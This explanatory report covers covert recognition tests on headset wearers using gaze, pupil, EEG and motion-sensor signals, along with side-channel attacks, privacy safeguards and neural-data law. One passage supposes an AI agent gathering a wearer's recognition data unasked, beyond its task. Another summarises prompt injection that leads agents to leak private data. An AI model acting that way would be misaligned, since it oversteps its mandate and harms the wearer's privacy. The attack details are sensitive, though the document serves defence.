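*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading assistant that works from video. Research glasses recorded what the reader saw, with a red dot marking the point of gaze. Every half second, GPT-4.1 identified the word or object the reader was looking at. After the reader finished, the model searched the resulting list for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant offered help.

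In a study with 36 people, readers recalled 96.3 percent of the tested facts after using this assistant and 88.9 percent after using one that received only the text. Their scores on definitions and deeper understanding did not reliably improve. Given two summaries of their reading, 23 of the 36 preferred the one based on gaze.

Several readers complained that the assistant treated rereading as a sign of confusion when they were checking something they understood well. One had skimmed a passage because the topic was familiar, and the assistant mistook this effect of familiarity for a need for more help. Danry and colleagues suspect that telling the model to look for difficulties encouraged it to find them. An agent told to look for recognition could similarly find it where there is none.

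In their early trials, the assistant also struggled to choose the right moment to interact. It interrupted people as they read, at such bad times that it frustrated them even when it had correctly identified the problem, so the researchers moved the help to the end. A covert test would need much better timing, since an irritating assistant draws attention to itself.

None of these systems followed anyone for months. Rosenberg argues that platforms will learn which tactics work on each person while the person learns nothing about the platform. This is plausible for choices and purchases, where companies already keep long records, but it remains conjecture for recognition. Long-term use would let an agent average out noise and learn a wearer's normal pupil size in different light. It would also make every repeated face more familiar to the wearer.

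### The closest thing to a demonstration

No published study seems to demonstrate the whole process, in which an AI agent chooses candidates based on what it knows about a person, presents them during ordinary use, reads the responses, chooses the next item, and correctly identifies whom the unsuspecting person recognizes. Several studies have demonstrated parts of this process with cooperative participants.

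Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020, *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*) showed 31 people a fast series of computer-generated faces and asked them to concentrate on, for example, the blond ones. After calibration, a detector distinguished the EEG responses to matching and non-matching faces with an average AUC of 0.789. The program then combined the faces that the detector classified as matching into a new one. When participants returned one to three months later, they judged that the new face fitted the category 90 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for faces produced from random feedback.

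Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, tried to identify a specific face without calibration. They recorded EEG from 29 people who kept one face in mind while other faces appeared every half second. Their algorithm takes a candidate face, assumes it is the right one, and trains a model to predict from the EEG how much each displayed face differs from it. The prediction should work best when the candidate is the face the person had in mind. Lange's uncalibrated search for a PIN used the same logic with six possible answers, while this method can search a continuous range of faces.

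In a separate check with 53 people, the faces the algorithm generated were indistinguishable from the targets. But the algorithm never recovered a face from a single person's session. The volunteers had kept different faces in mind, so the researchers mathematically adjusted the displayed images as if everyone had shared a target. They then pooled 9,234 responses (about 318 per person), equivalent to 77 minutes of continuous viewing.

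A program can also use a person's EEG to choose what to show them next. In *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten people memorized an image, and their EEG guided which images an AI system generated. Over ten steps, the participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the one they had memorized. The researchers dropped four of the ten from a further analysis because of poor recordings, but documented no numerical threshold for exclusion. The method scores each image by how closely the brain response to it resembles a target response, which an agent trying to find out whom a journalist knows would not have.

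All three studies depend on participants deliberately concentrating on a face or a category, which makes matching images important to them. A headset wearer going about their day has no such goal. The studies show that software can use noisy brain responses to steer a series of images, but not how well this would work if a face stood out only because of an old memory.

### Three possible culprits

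The same sensor readings could reach different hands, and the likely culprit affects what an assessor should look for.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the device and its agent, has the most complete access, since it may control the display, receive eye data, hold years of messages and contacts, and update the software at any time. It could learn whom a wearer recognizes without planning to. An advertising system that rewards whatever holds a wearer's attention could end up favoring pictures of people the wearer knows, and the record of what worked would then reveal some of those people. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) notes that the party that keeps an agent running may not be the person it acts for. A wearer might withdraw permission for a task while the company still controls the machine. Ferreira also warns that an assistant that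 is always present without an explicit mandate can drift into surveillance.

An outsider would have to work through the agent or an app. The familiar method is to hide instructions in a web page or message so that the agent sends private data to the attacker. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a less obvious attack in which the agent never sends private text. A website offers an agent several clearly different resources, the agent picks one partly because of what it knows about its user, and the website sees which one it requested. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring an agent's hidden profile of its user from the agent's behavior.

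This route can leak much more than a sensor does. If an agent's choice among ten links depended entirely on which of ten people its user knows, a single request would reveal up to 3.32 bits, as much as 12 ideal questions with the 80/20 detector. The outsider wouldn't need access to the headset's cameras if the agent had stored the answer, whether from pupil data or an email.

The agent could also start collecting recognition data without being asked. An assistant that reminds its wearer of people's names would work better if it knew which faces the wearer had already recognized, and a capable agent with access to pupil data might try to find out. There is no published case of this, so it remains a conjecture about how agents pursue useful goals. However, *GazeMind* suggests a similar combination of sensing and agent, in which the agent would act on the system's estimates, for example by delaying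 notifications when the wearer is busy.

An agent acting on its own might also do harm by being wrong. If it tested ten candidates with the 80/20 detector and noted "knows this person" after a single positive response, 69 percent of these notes would be false. Nobody would have a reason to check them, and they could stay in the agent's memory, where the operator or an outsider might later find one and link the journalist to a stranger.

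## Testing technical safeguards

Suppose a headset maker blurs the eye-tracking data before any app receives it, and a study finds that software can no longer identify the wearer from the data. This would do little for the journalist, because the assistant already has the wearer's identity. The journalist needs to hide which of the ten faces they recognize, and the study didn't test whether the blurred data still reveals that.

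A safeguard against covert recognition tests has to work even when the adversary chooses what the wearer sees, knows when each item appeared, and can show it repeatedly. It passes if the adversary still can't tell which items the wearer recognizes.

Most published defenses for eye data aim to hide who a person is, rather than what they recognize. Steil and Huang (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, added noise to eye-movement data from 20 people. Software could no longer identify the people or infer their gender, but it could still tell what type of document they were reading. Because the noise left some differences that depend on what a person is looking at, the response to a familiar face might survive too.

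*Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) combined a defense for gaze with one for head motion, again to stop software from identifying the user. The gaze defense replaces each measurement with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds of data. This would blur individual fixations, but the smoothing is the same every time. If the wearer's eyes behave differently for a known face, a smaller difference would remain, and repeated viewings could reveal it.

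### Limiting what apps receive

The most direct safeguard is to keep sensor data away from software that could misuse it. Permission prompts let the wearer decide whether an app can read a sensor, but they usually name the sensor and not what its data could reveal. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, whose main studies surveyed 1,050 people in the United States and Germany, found that people were generally concerned about privacy once they knew what software could infer from eye data. A wearer who has to use gaze to press buttons may have no practical way to refuse, and an assistant built into the headset might never need permission.

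With on-device processing, the headset analyzes the camera images itself and sends out only the results. This keeps years of eye recordings off the company's servers, where thieves or employees could access them. But the harmful result, that the wearer knows a particular person, is small enough to send easily. An assistant running on the headset could also carry out the whole recognition test there.

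In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that protection has to prevent inferences beyond what the task requires, as well as hide raw signals. A system that recognizes emotions, for example, shouldn't expose the person's identity. By the same rule, a headset that lets people press buttons by looking needs to send an app only the button the wearer pressed, not their pupil size or a record of every face they glanced at.

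Apple's Vision Pro uses gaze data internally and sends apps only the item the wearer selected. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Meta Quest Pro and Varjo XR-4 can give apps a continuous stream of gaze data, subject to permission prompts or system settings. Samsung's Galaxy XR lets apps request either coarse or fine gaze data.

Releasing only the wearer's selections is the strongest access limit for protecting what they recognize, because it withholds all involuntary signals. A selection can still reveal something, but the wearer chose to make it.

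*A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* proposes an intermediate design, in which a gatekeeper in the headset's software gives apps processed features instead of raw gaze data. Whether this hides what a person recognizes depends on the features. The number and length of fixations on each object would be natural features to release, but gaze-based recognition tests mainly use those same measurements. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) shows that combining gaze data into a heat map doesn't guarantee privacy either, and Celniak's classifier used heat maps to judge whether people recognized a face.

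### Gaze from graphics performance

Four studies from 2026 show how information can get past limits like these. The first is about foveated rendering, in which a headset saves computing power by drawing in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. The headset therefore uses gaze data internally even if no app is allowed to read it.

Maynard and colleagues showed that an ordinary app could estimate where the wearer was looking from how fast the graphics ran. Apps can usually read this speed because developers need it to make their software run smoothly. In a test with 15 people wearing a Meta Quest Pro, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 vertically. A typical headset eye tracker is accurate to within 2 to 3 degrees. Participants rated the picture quality about the same whether or not the attack was running.

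This would help only a little with a recognition test. A face 15 centimeters wide seen from one meter away covers about 9 degrees, so the app could often tell which of several well-separated faces the wearer was looking at. But it got only one estimate per second, too few to time single fixations, and it learned nothing about pupil size. Maynard and colleagues did not try to infer anything about the wearers from the estimates, and they did not run the attack on the Vision Pro, where it would matter most because apps have no other access to gaze. The Vision Pro has the two features the attack needs, since it uses gaze for rendering and lets apps read performance data.

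The researchers also built a tool that detects the attack's regular pattern. It worked almost perfectly on one-second stretches of data (an F1 score of 0.99), but they expect that an attacker could vary the pattern to avoid it. Capping the frame rate would hide one of the useful measurements but leave others. Reducing the foveation strength, which is the difference in detail between the center and the edges of the view, also helps. For one participant, cutting it to a tenth raised the attack's horizontal error from 2.8 to 9.3 degrees, but this would give up much of the computing power that foveation saves.

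Varjo told the researchers that the attack did not fit its security model, because its customers use the headset for research and business. Meta had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper.

### Brain signals from motion sensors

Ni, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *When VR Meets BCI* that their system, BraveSpy, reconstructs a headset wearer's EEG using only the headset's motion sensors, which apps can generally read without permission. From the reconstructed signal, software identified which of 40 kinds of picture a person was looking at 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

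In their explanation, a picture makes the pupils widen or shrink, the iris muscles cause tiny vibrations around the eyes, and the headset's motion sensors pick these up. Because pupil changes go along with brain activity, software can then learn to predict that activity from the vibrations.

The experiments don't show this chain. Ni and colleagues report no pupil measurements and cite earlier papers for the link between pupils and EEG. Their EEG came from a headband with a single electrode on the forehead, which also picks up blinks, eye movements and facial muscle activity. The same movements could shake a headset strapped to the face. The electrode and motion sensor readings may therefore have agreed because both recorded movement.

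Ni and colleagues argue that head movement can't explain their results, because accuracy on the pictures rose from 41.0 percent with the raw motion data to 67.2 percent with the reconstructed EEG. But the software computes the reconstruction from the motion data alone, so the reconstruction can't contain any information about the picture that the motion data lacked. Training on EEG recordings may have helped the software find useful patterns in the motion data, whether or not head movement caused them.

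The motion sensors do seem to leak information about what was on the screen. Accuracy was still 59.6 percent when the training and test sessions were at least a week apart, and it averaged 54.5 percent on four people whose data the software had not seen. But an adversary who controls the display already has this information. The study didn't compare familiar faces with unfamiliar ones, so it provides no evidence that motion sensors reveal recognition.

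Adding random noise to the motion data cut accuracy on the pictures by about 39 percent, but accuracy was still far above chance. Noise can also make a headset respond more slowly to head movements. Ni and colleagues suggest asking wearers' permission for each sensor and letting them limit how often an app can read it. *Computer science study reveals potential privacy risk in virtual reality headsets*, a statement from KAUST, the Saudi university where Ni works, also recommends stronger permission controls.

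### Typed text from a laptop's motion sensor

The evidence is much stronger for laptops. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, MacBook?*, found that ordinary programs could read the motion sensor inside recent MacBooks without asking the user. The sensor picks up the vibration of each key press, and the researchers tested software that used these vibrations to work out what people typed. The software had not been trained on data from the three people in the test or the laptops they used. One person typed at a café table, one with the laptop on their lap and one on a soft mattress. On average, the software got 6 percent of the characters wrong.

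It also guessed passwords of eight to ten random letters and digits, and the correct password was among its five best guesses 87 percent of the time. Random passwords are harder to recover from sound than ordinary text, but they gave little protection here.

The attack works only if its program is already running on the laptop in the logged-in user's account, and that account has administrator rights, which a Mac's first account has by default. The attack was also less accurate for the fastest typist, whose key presses overlapped.

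Apple reproduced the leak and told the researchers in May 2026 that it was working on a fix. The researchers recommend requiring programs to get permission to read the sensor, as they already must for the microphone and the keyboard. They also tested a simpler remedy, limiting how often a program can read the sensor. The table shows the results for one typist.

| Sensor readings per second | Correct password among the five best guesses | Wrong characters in sentences, after correction by a language model |
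|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 31% | 18.6% |
| 100 | 8% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 35.9% |

The limit protects passwords much better than ordinary writing. At 100 readings per second, about the rate that iPhones allow, the software still got five out of six characters right in sentences. Someone could probably follow most of a message about a confidential source, even if the source's name came out garbled.

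### Cameras that record unreadable images

Another approach is to use a lensless eye camera, which has a patterned layer instead of a lens and records a smear that no person would recognize as an eye. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, simulated such images for 36 people. Software identified the person correctly 96.7 percent of the time from these images, compared with 97.7 percent from ordinary pictures of the eye and 2.8 percent by guessing.

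Six simple measurements, such as the position of the eye in the picture and its brightness, were enough for 95.5 percent accuracy, so the software may not have recognized the eyes themselves. The data set had no separate sessions to compare, so some of the accuracy could come from how the headset sat on each person that day. Either way, software can easily use some images that a person can't read.

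Vimalkanth and Mitra also tested having the headset release only the gaze direction. Software identified the person 72.6 percent of the time from exact directions, but 38.1 percent of the time when directions were rounded to one of 128 zones. Rounding increased the average gaze error by only 0.3 degrees.

This trade-off seems good for protecting identity but probably not for hiding what the wearer recognizes. Each zone covers about 6 by 7.5 degrees, which is smaller than a face seen from a meter away, so the rounded data would usually still show which of several faces the wearer was looking at, and for how long. The study did not test whether software could measure pupil size from the lensless images.

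### Differential privacy for one wearer

When an app does need sensor data, the headset can add random noise to it. Differential privacy is a formal way to decide how much. Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020), in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, give the standard definition. A method M provides ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs:

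Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not one person's record is in the data. The noise needed is proportional to the largest change one record could make to the output, divided by ε.

The definition usually protects one person's record within a group. A headset has a single wearer, so it would instead have to hide which face the wearer knows. If a headset met the definition in this sense, an adversary who started with ten equally likely faces could raise the probability of the right face to at most e^ε / (e^ε + 9). This limit is 23 percent for ε = 1, which is fairly good protection, and 94 percent for ε = 5, which is almost none.

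If the noise in each release is independent, the values of ε add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1, and 50 have a total of 5. An adversary who can repeat items can therefore turn good protection into poor protection.

Some published systems use values of ε so large that the privacy guarantee means little. *E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026) describes a radio transmitter that adds noise to the readings of unmodified EEG headsets, for example in a classroom. It reports ε = 38.12 for 100 participants, which means an outcome could be about 36 quadrillion times as likely with a person's data as without it. The formula used to set the noise also assumes that ε is no greater than 1.

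The system protects individuals only in the group's combined data, so it also needs encryption to keep anyone from seeing the separate recordings. In its formula, the noise each person must add shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. All else being equal, a single wearer would need ten times as much noise as each of 100 participants.

### How repetition removes noise

Noise added without a formal privacy definition has the same weakness. If a headset adds fresh, independent noise each time an item appears, averaging n showings divides the noise by √n, so an adversary can cancel a tripling of the noise by showing each item nine times as often. Testing the journalist's ten faces at Lange's calibrated rates takes up to seven minutes without added noise. With the noise tripled, it would take between 7.5 minutes and an hour, or at most two minutes a day over a month.

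Averaging can likewise shrink noise that looks overwhelming in a single reading. For 100 people wearing five-electrode headsets, Kalupahana and colleagues calculate that ε = 32 requires noise of about 34 microvolts per reading. In Kim's staged theft, the P300 for the stolen item was only about 2.4 microvolts larger than for the other items. But a P300 test averages about 25 of this headset's readings over a tenth of a second, which cuts the noise to about 7 microvolts. Averaging over 30 showings cuts it further, to about 1.3 microvolts.

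An adversary may be able to reduce the noise without showing the item again, because eye-tracking data changes slowly compared with how often the tracker measures it. At 90 readings per second, the pupil barely changes over a tenth of a second, so nine readings in a row contain nearly the same value with nine different errors. Averaging them cuts the noise to a third.

Bozkir and colleagues designed their method for this problem. It splits a recording into short pieces, describes each piece by its slowest variations, and adds noise to that description. One version uses the changes between successive values, which resemble each other less than the values themselves. In tests on two public data sets, the method hid people's identities better than earlier methods, and software could still classify what they were reading. The researchers also corrected a mistake in an earlier proof about how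 much noise such a method needs.

This method stops an adversary from averaging neighboring readings, but not from showing the same face again next week. It also relies on a trusted party to hold the exact data and add noise before release, and no such party exists if the company that runs the headset is the adversary.

The 2023 survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* describes alternatives such as k-anonymity, which makes each person's record look like those of at least k − 1 others. K-anonymity also protects a person's identity, which the assistant already knows.

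Adding noise may protect pupil data better than brain-wave data, because the pupil response wears off with repetition. An adversary who gets only a few useful responses to each photograph can't average away much of the noise, unless they have many photographs of the same person.

### Fixed noise and caps on releases

One defense against repeated showings is to fix the noise for each item. The first time a face appears, the headset would draw a random error and add that same error to the pupil data every time the face appears. Averaging would remove other noise but not this error, so more showings would eventually stop helping an attacker.

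The protection depends on the size of the error. Suppose the fixed errors have a standard deviation twice as large as the wearer's response to a known face. With ten faces, an adversary who picked the one with the strongest response would be right about 20 percent of the time, however often they repeated the test, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

But the headset would have to know that two different photographs show the same person. Otherwise, the adversary could use 20 photographs of the source, each with its own error, and average out the errors. A headset that recognizes everyone it displays creates a new privacy risk. The errors would also have to be secret and different for each wearer, or someone could measure them on another headset and subtract them. And they couldn't apply to the gaze point, because the wearer would keep pressing the wrong buttons.

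A cap on total releases is simpler. The headset would give each app a fixed allowance, such as ten releases at ε = 0.1, and release nothing more once the app had used it up. This limits what an adversary can learn, however they choose the items. But any feature that depends on the data would also stop working, so a cap suits an app that needs a few measurements, such as a vision check, better than a game that follows the eyes continuously. The allowance would also have to cover all apps from the same company and survive reinstallation, or the adversary could get a new one.

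### Hiding when keys were pressed

Sending data at fixed intervals can protect timing without adding noise. OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, began doing this for keystrokes in 2023. It sends them every 20 milliseconds by default and adds fake keystrokes for a short time after the typing stops. An observer on the network sees a steady stream and learns roughly when the typing began and ended. Watching someone type the same thing repeatedly doesn't help the observer, because the gaps between packets no longer depend on which keys the person pressed. The change adds some traffic and a delay too short for most people to notice.

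This protects against an outsider watching the network, but not against the program that receives the keystrokes. A web browser could round the keystroke times before passing them to a page, but rounding alone is weak protection. People's typing varies by more than 20 milliseconds from one attempt to the next, so the rounding errors would tend to average out if someone typed the same name many times. A stronger option is a text box, controlled by the browser or the operating system, that gives the page only the finished text. The page would still receive any name the journalist entered, but not the typing rhythm, and it couldn't offer search suggestions during typing.

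### Limits and records for the display

A recognition test needs control of the display, so safeguards can also restrict what a program shows. At Lange's calibrated rates, an assistant would have to show the journalist's ten faces between 50 and 400 times in total. Spread over a month, that is two to 13 pictures a day, few enough to hide in a news feed. A rule could bar programs from showing the same person more than four times a month unless the wearer asks to see them, which is just below Lange's minimum of five showings per item. To enforce the rule, the headset would again have to recognize faces, and a slideshow of family photographs would need an exception.

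The headset could also set a minimum time for showing each picture. This would block the fast streams of names and the single hidden frames that some experiments used, and would give wearers a chance to notice the pictures and look away. But films show at least 24 frames a second, so the rule would have to distinguish a film's ordinary frames from a face slipped in among them.

A log can help detect tests that limits don't prevent. It would record when each picture appeared, which program chose it, and which programs received sensor data in the next few seconds. A concealed information test should appear in the log as a small set of faces that keep coming up at similar rates, although the wearer never asked for them. But a careful adversary could use politicians and actors from the day's news as the irrelevant items, which would make the pattern look much like an ordinary feed. Maynard and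 colleagues' detector has the same problem with attackers who vary their methods.

The log would itself be sensitive, because it could be combined with eye data to provide the timing information that a recognition test needs. It should therefore stay on the device, where only the wearer or an auditor can open it, and the headset should delete old entries. A log also can reveal a test only after it has started, and it is worthless as evidence against a company that can edit it.

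### Separating the display from the sensors

The best safeguard for this problem is to prevent any single program from both choosing what the wearer sees and receiving the wearer's responses. The assistant could pick pictures without getting eye data, and another program could receive eye data, for example to check for tiredness, without knowing what was on the screen. Even unlimited repetition would then be of little use, because neither program could match a response to a picture.

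The separation has to cover conclusions as well as raw data. If the eye-tracking software tells the assistant after each picture whether the wearer seemed interested, the assistant has a detector again. A feed that ranks pictures by how long people look at them also reconnects the two sides, even if nobody intended it. A company could also combine records from two of its apps on its servers, so the rule has to apply to companies as well as individual apps.

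The separation would rule out some of the most attractive features of an assistant on a headset. The reading assistant that Danry and colleagues built, for example, needs both the text and the reader's gaze position. One compromise would be to release a single gaze point when the wearer asks something like "What is that building?" The wearer would then start each exchange, and the assistant couldn't collect responses to pictures it had selected.

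A company that makes the headset, the operating system and the assistant could break the separation with a software update. The safeguard works against that company only if someone else can check the software, or if the hardware prevents the assistant from accessing eye data.

### Ratings for the headset case

No published study appears to have tested these safeguards against a recognition test on a headset, so the ratings are judgments. They assume the adversary controls the pictures, can repeat them over weeks and is testing an unsuspecting wearer.

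| Safeguard | Against an outside app | Against the company that runs the headset | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Weak, since the wearer may agree without knowing the risk | None | More decisions for the wearer |
| On-device processing | Weak if the app also runs on the device | Weak, since conclusions can still leave the device | Less computing power for the analysis |
| Releasing only selections | Strong, apart from leaks such as foveated rendering | None | No apps that respond to gaze |
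| Restricting motion and graphics data | Useful only alongside other limits | None | Harder to develop fast apps, slower tracking |
| Lensless cameras or coarse gaze | Weak | Weak | Slightly less accurate gaze |
| Fresh noise each time | Weak, because averaging removes it | None if the company holds the exact data | Less accurate data |
| Noise fixed for each face | Moderate for pupil size | None if the company holds the exact data | The headset must recognize the faces it shows |
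| Cap on total releases | Strong if the cap is low and apps can't reset it | None if the company sets the cap | Features stop when the allowance runs out |
| Hiding key timing | Irrelevant to faces, strong for typing rhythm | None | No suggestions while typing |
| Display limits and logs | Moderate, since a slow test may look like a normal feed | Weak unless an outsider can check the log | The log is itself sensitive |
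| Separating the display from the sensors | Strong | Strong only if an outsider can verify it | No assistant that continuously follows the wearer's gaze |

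## Checking what the law covers

Most technical safeguards don't work against the company that runs the headset, so protection from that company depends largely on the law. Suppose its software has stored the note "this person knows that face" about the journalist. The journalist's source is in the same danger whether the software inferred this from brain waves, the eyes or typing, but American laws on neural data protect the journalist mainly when it used brain waves. European law depends less on the signal and more on what the software infers and who uses the result.

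### State laws on neural data

Colorado passed the first of these laws, *House Bill 24-1058*, in 2024. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body, including those that control the pupils and fingers. EEG clearly fits the definition. A court could rule either way on pupil size, because a camera records the nerves' effect on the pupil rather than the nerves themselves. Key timing fits less well, since it records only when the fingers press keys.

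Colorado protects neural data as a type of "biological data," which the act limits to data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) found it unclear whether this limit applies to neural data, and whether the law covers conclusions drawn from a recording as well as the recording itself. A recognition test doesn't identify the journalist wearing the headset, whose identity is already known, but it could identify the journalist's source. The act doesn't specify whose identity counts, so the journalist's lawyers could argue that identifying the source is enough, though no court seems to have considered this.

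California's definition of neural data excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information." In its bill analysis, *SB 1223* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that all human behavior results from nervous system activity, so without the exclusion almost any measurement of a person might count as neural data. It gave pupil dilation and motor activity as examples of nonneural information. Conclusions drawn from a person's eyes or typing therefore fall outside the definition, while those drawn from EEG probably fall inside it.

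The journalist would still have some rights over a conclusion drawn from gaze. In California, an inference is personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behavior or attitudes. The journalist could ask to see the note and have it deleted, if they knew to ask. With EEG data, they could also tell the company to use it only for the service they requested, but the company doesn't need their permission before collecting it.

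The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) explicitly excludes "pupil dilation, motor activity, and breathing rate." The bill added neurotechnology to an older genetic privacy law, but most of the duties still apply to an "entity," defined as an organization that offers genetic tests or handles genetic data. A company that sells only EEG headsets may therefore have no duties to its customers under the law. The law limits government more clearly and requires state agencies to have a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena to collect or use such data.

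Connecticut's protection for neural data covers only the central nervous system. However, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Connecting the Dots*, the same amendments protect information derived from biometric data even if nobody uses it to identify a person. That might cover eye-camera recordings, if a court accepted that they were biometric data.

Vermont became the fifth state in 2026. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new act, notes that it applies to any company that handles the neural data of 3,000 residents, whatever its revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A separate act, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but imposes no duties on companies.

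| State | Status in December 2026 | Conclusion from EEG | Conclusion from gaze or pupils | Conclusion from typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| California | In force since January 2025 | Probably covered | Ordinary personal information | Ordinary personal information |
| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Covered, but perhaps not for headset makers | Excluded | Excluded |
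| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Probably covered | Covered only if the recording counts as biometric | Probably not covered |
| Vermont | Takes effect in January 2028 | Probably covered | Not neural data, but possibly biometric | Not neural data |

Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

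### Federal and workplace rules in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including misuse of neural data, but only case by case. These powers don't depend on the type of signal, so they could also apply to a company that promised to use eye tracking only for selecting buttons and then secretly used it to test whom the wearer knew.

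In September 2025 three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and related measurements such as eye-tracking patterns. The bill would give headset wearers no new rights. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

California went further for employees in September 2026, when the governor signed a bill restricting AI surveillance at work that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An EEG recognition test would collect such data. An eye-camera test may raise the same question as in Colorado.

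### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers physical, physiological and behavioral characteristics and doesn't require that the data identify anyone. EEG, pupil size and typing rhythm would probably all qualify as biometric data, so the answer would be the same for all three versions of the headset case.

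The definition probably doesn't cover recognition, which is neither an emotion nor an intention. The act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. On the most natural reading, the definition would cover a program that reported "is pleased to see this face" but not one that reported "knows this face" from the same pupil measurements. A regulator might still apply the definition if the seller marketed the tool as a way to catch people hiding something, since hiding something is arguably an intention. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on the point.

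The gap matters most at work. An employer might show employees photographs of reporters to find out who leaked a document. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, not from written text. The employer's test uses biometric data, but the ban wouldn't cover it if recognition isn't an emotion. If the software also reported which employees looked nervous, the ban would apply.

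Police use falls under the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes AI that police or migration authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools." This entry doesn't mention emotions or biometric data. Examiners already run concealed information tests on polygraph machines, so an AI version would fit the entry well, whatever sensor it used. The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and allow for human oversight.

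Those duties have not taken effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The employer's test might fall under another high-risk entry, for AI that monitors and evaluates workers, but the same delay applies.

A consumer assistant that tests its wearer fits none of these entries. The act bans subliminal techniques, which might include the single-frame faces in the film experiment, but only if they distort people's behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A test that only measures a response doesn't change what the person does.

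### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to treating the three cases alike. The note about the journalist is personal data whichever signal produced it. The company needs a legal basis for creating it, must tell the wearer about it, and can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A covert test would almost certainly break the duty to inform. It would also be hard to discover, which is one reason the display log described earlier would be useful as evidence.

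The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. Whom a person recognizes isn't one of these categories, but Horiuchi points out that the stricter rules can also apply when data reveals one of them indirectly. Recognizing a cancer specialist or a union organizer might reveal health or union membership, while recognizing a neighbor usually wouldn't reveal anything in these categories. How well the GDPR protects the note would therefore depend on whose face it was.

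### UNESCO and Chile

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It applies the same principles to neural and non-neural data whenever the data allows inferences about mental states, so it covers gaze and typing as well as EEG. Under it, governments should consider treating all such data as sensitive, but the recommendation is only advisory. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) describes the recommendation's role as setting a shared standard and encouraging reform in each country.

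Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Read literally, the phrase could include pupil size and typing, a problem the California committee wanted to avoid. The best-known case under the amendment concerned EEG, so it didn't settle whether the amendment covers those other signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset and complained that the company kept his brain data in its cloud and that he couldn't export it without a paid license. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The court also reasoned that a customer who agrees to a product's terms hasn't agreed to the use of their data for research.

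### Tests that people can't easily refuse

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector covers any device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. If an employer tested whether an employee knew a reporter's face and concluded that the employee had lied, the act would probably apply. An employer who recorded only that the employee recognized the face could argue that the result is not an opinion about honesty.

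An exemption for investigations of theft and similar losses covers only polygraphs, not EEG headsets or eye trackers. Government employers are exempt altogether.

American courts have rarely considered P300 evidence. Farwell, whose method other researchers dispute, tested Terry Harrington, whom an Iowa jury had convicted of murder in 1978. He reported that Harrington's brain held no record of details from the crime scene. A judge heard the evidence in 2001 but decided it would not have changed the verdict. Two years later the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the prosecution had withheld police reports, without ruling on the brain-wave test. In 2005 Oklahoma's highest criminal court rejected a similar claim from a death row prisoner, Jimmy Ray Slaughter, having found little evidence beyond Farwell's own affidavit that the method was accurate.

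No American appeals court seems to have approved a P300 test as proof of what someone knows. Federal judges consider a method's error rate, among other things, and the error rates of P300 tests vary widely between experiments.

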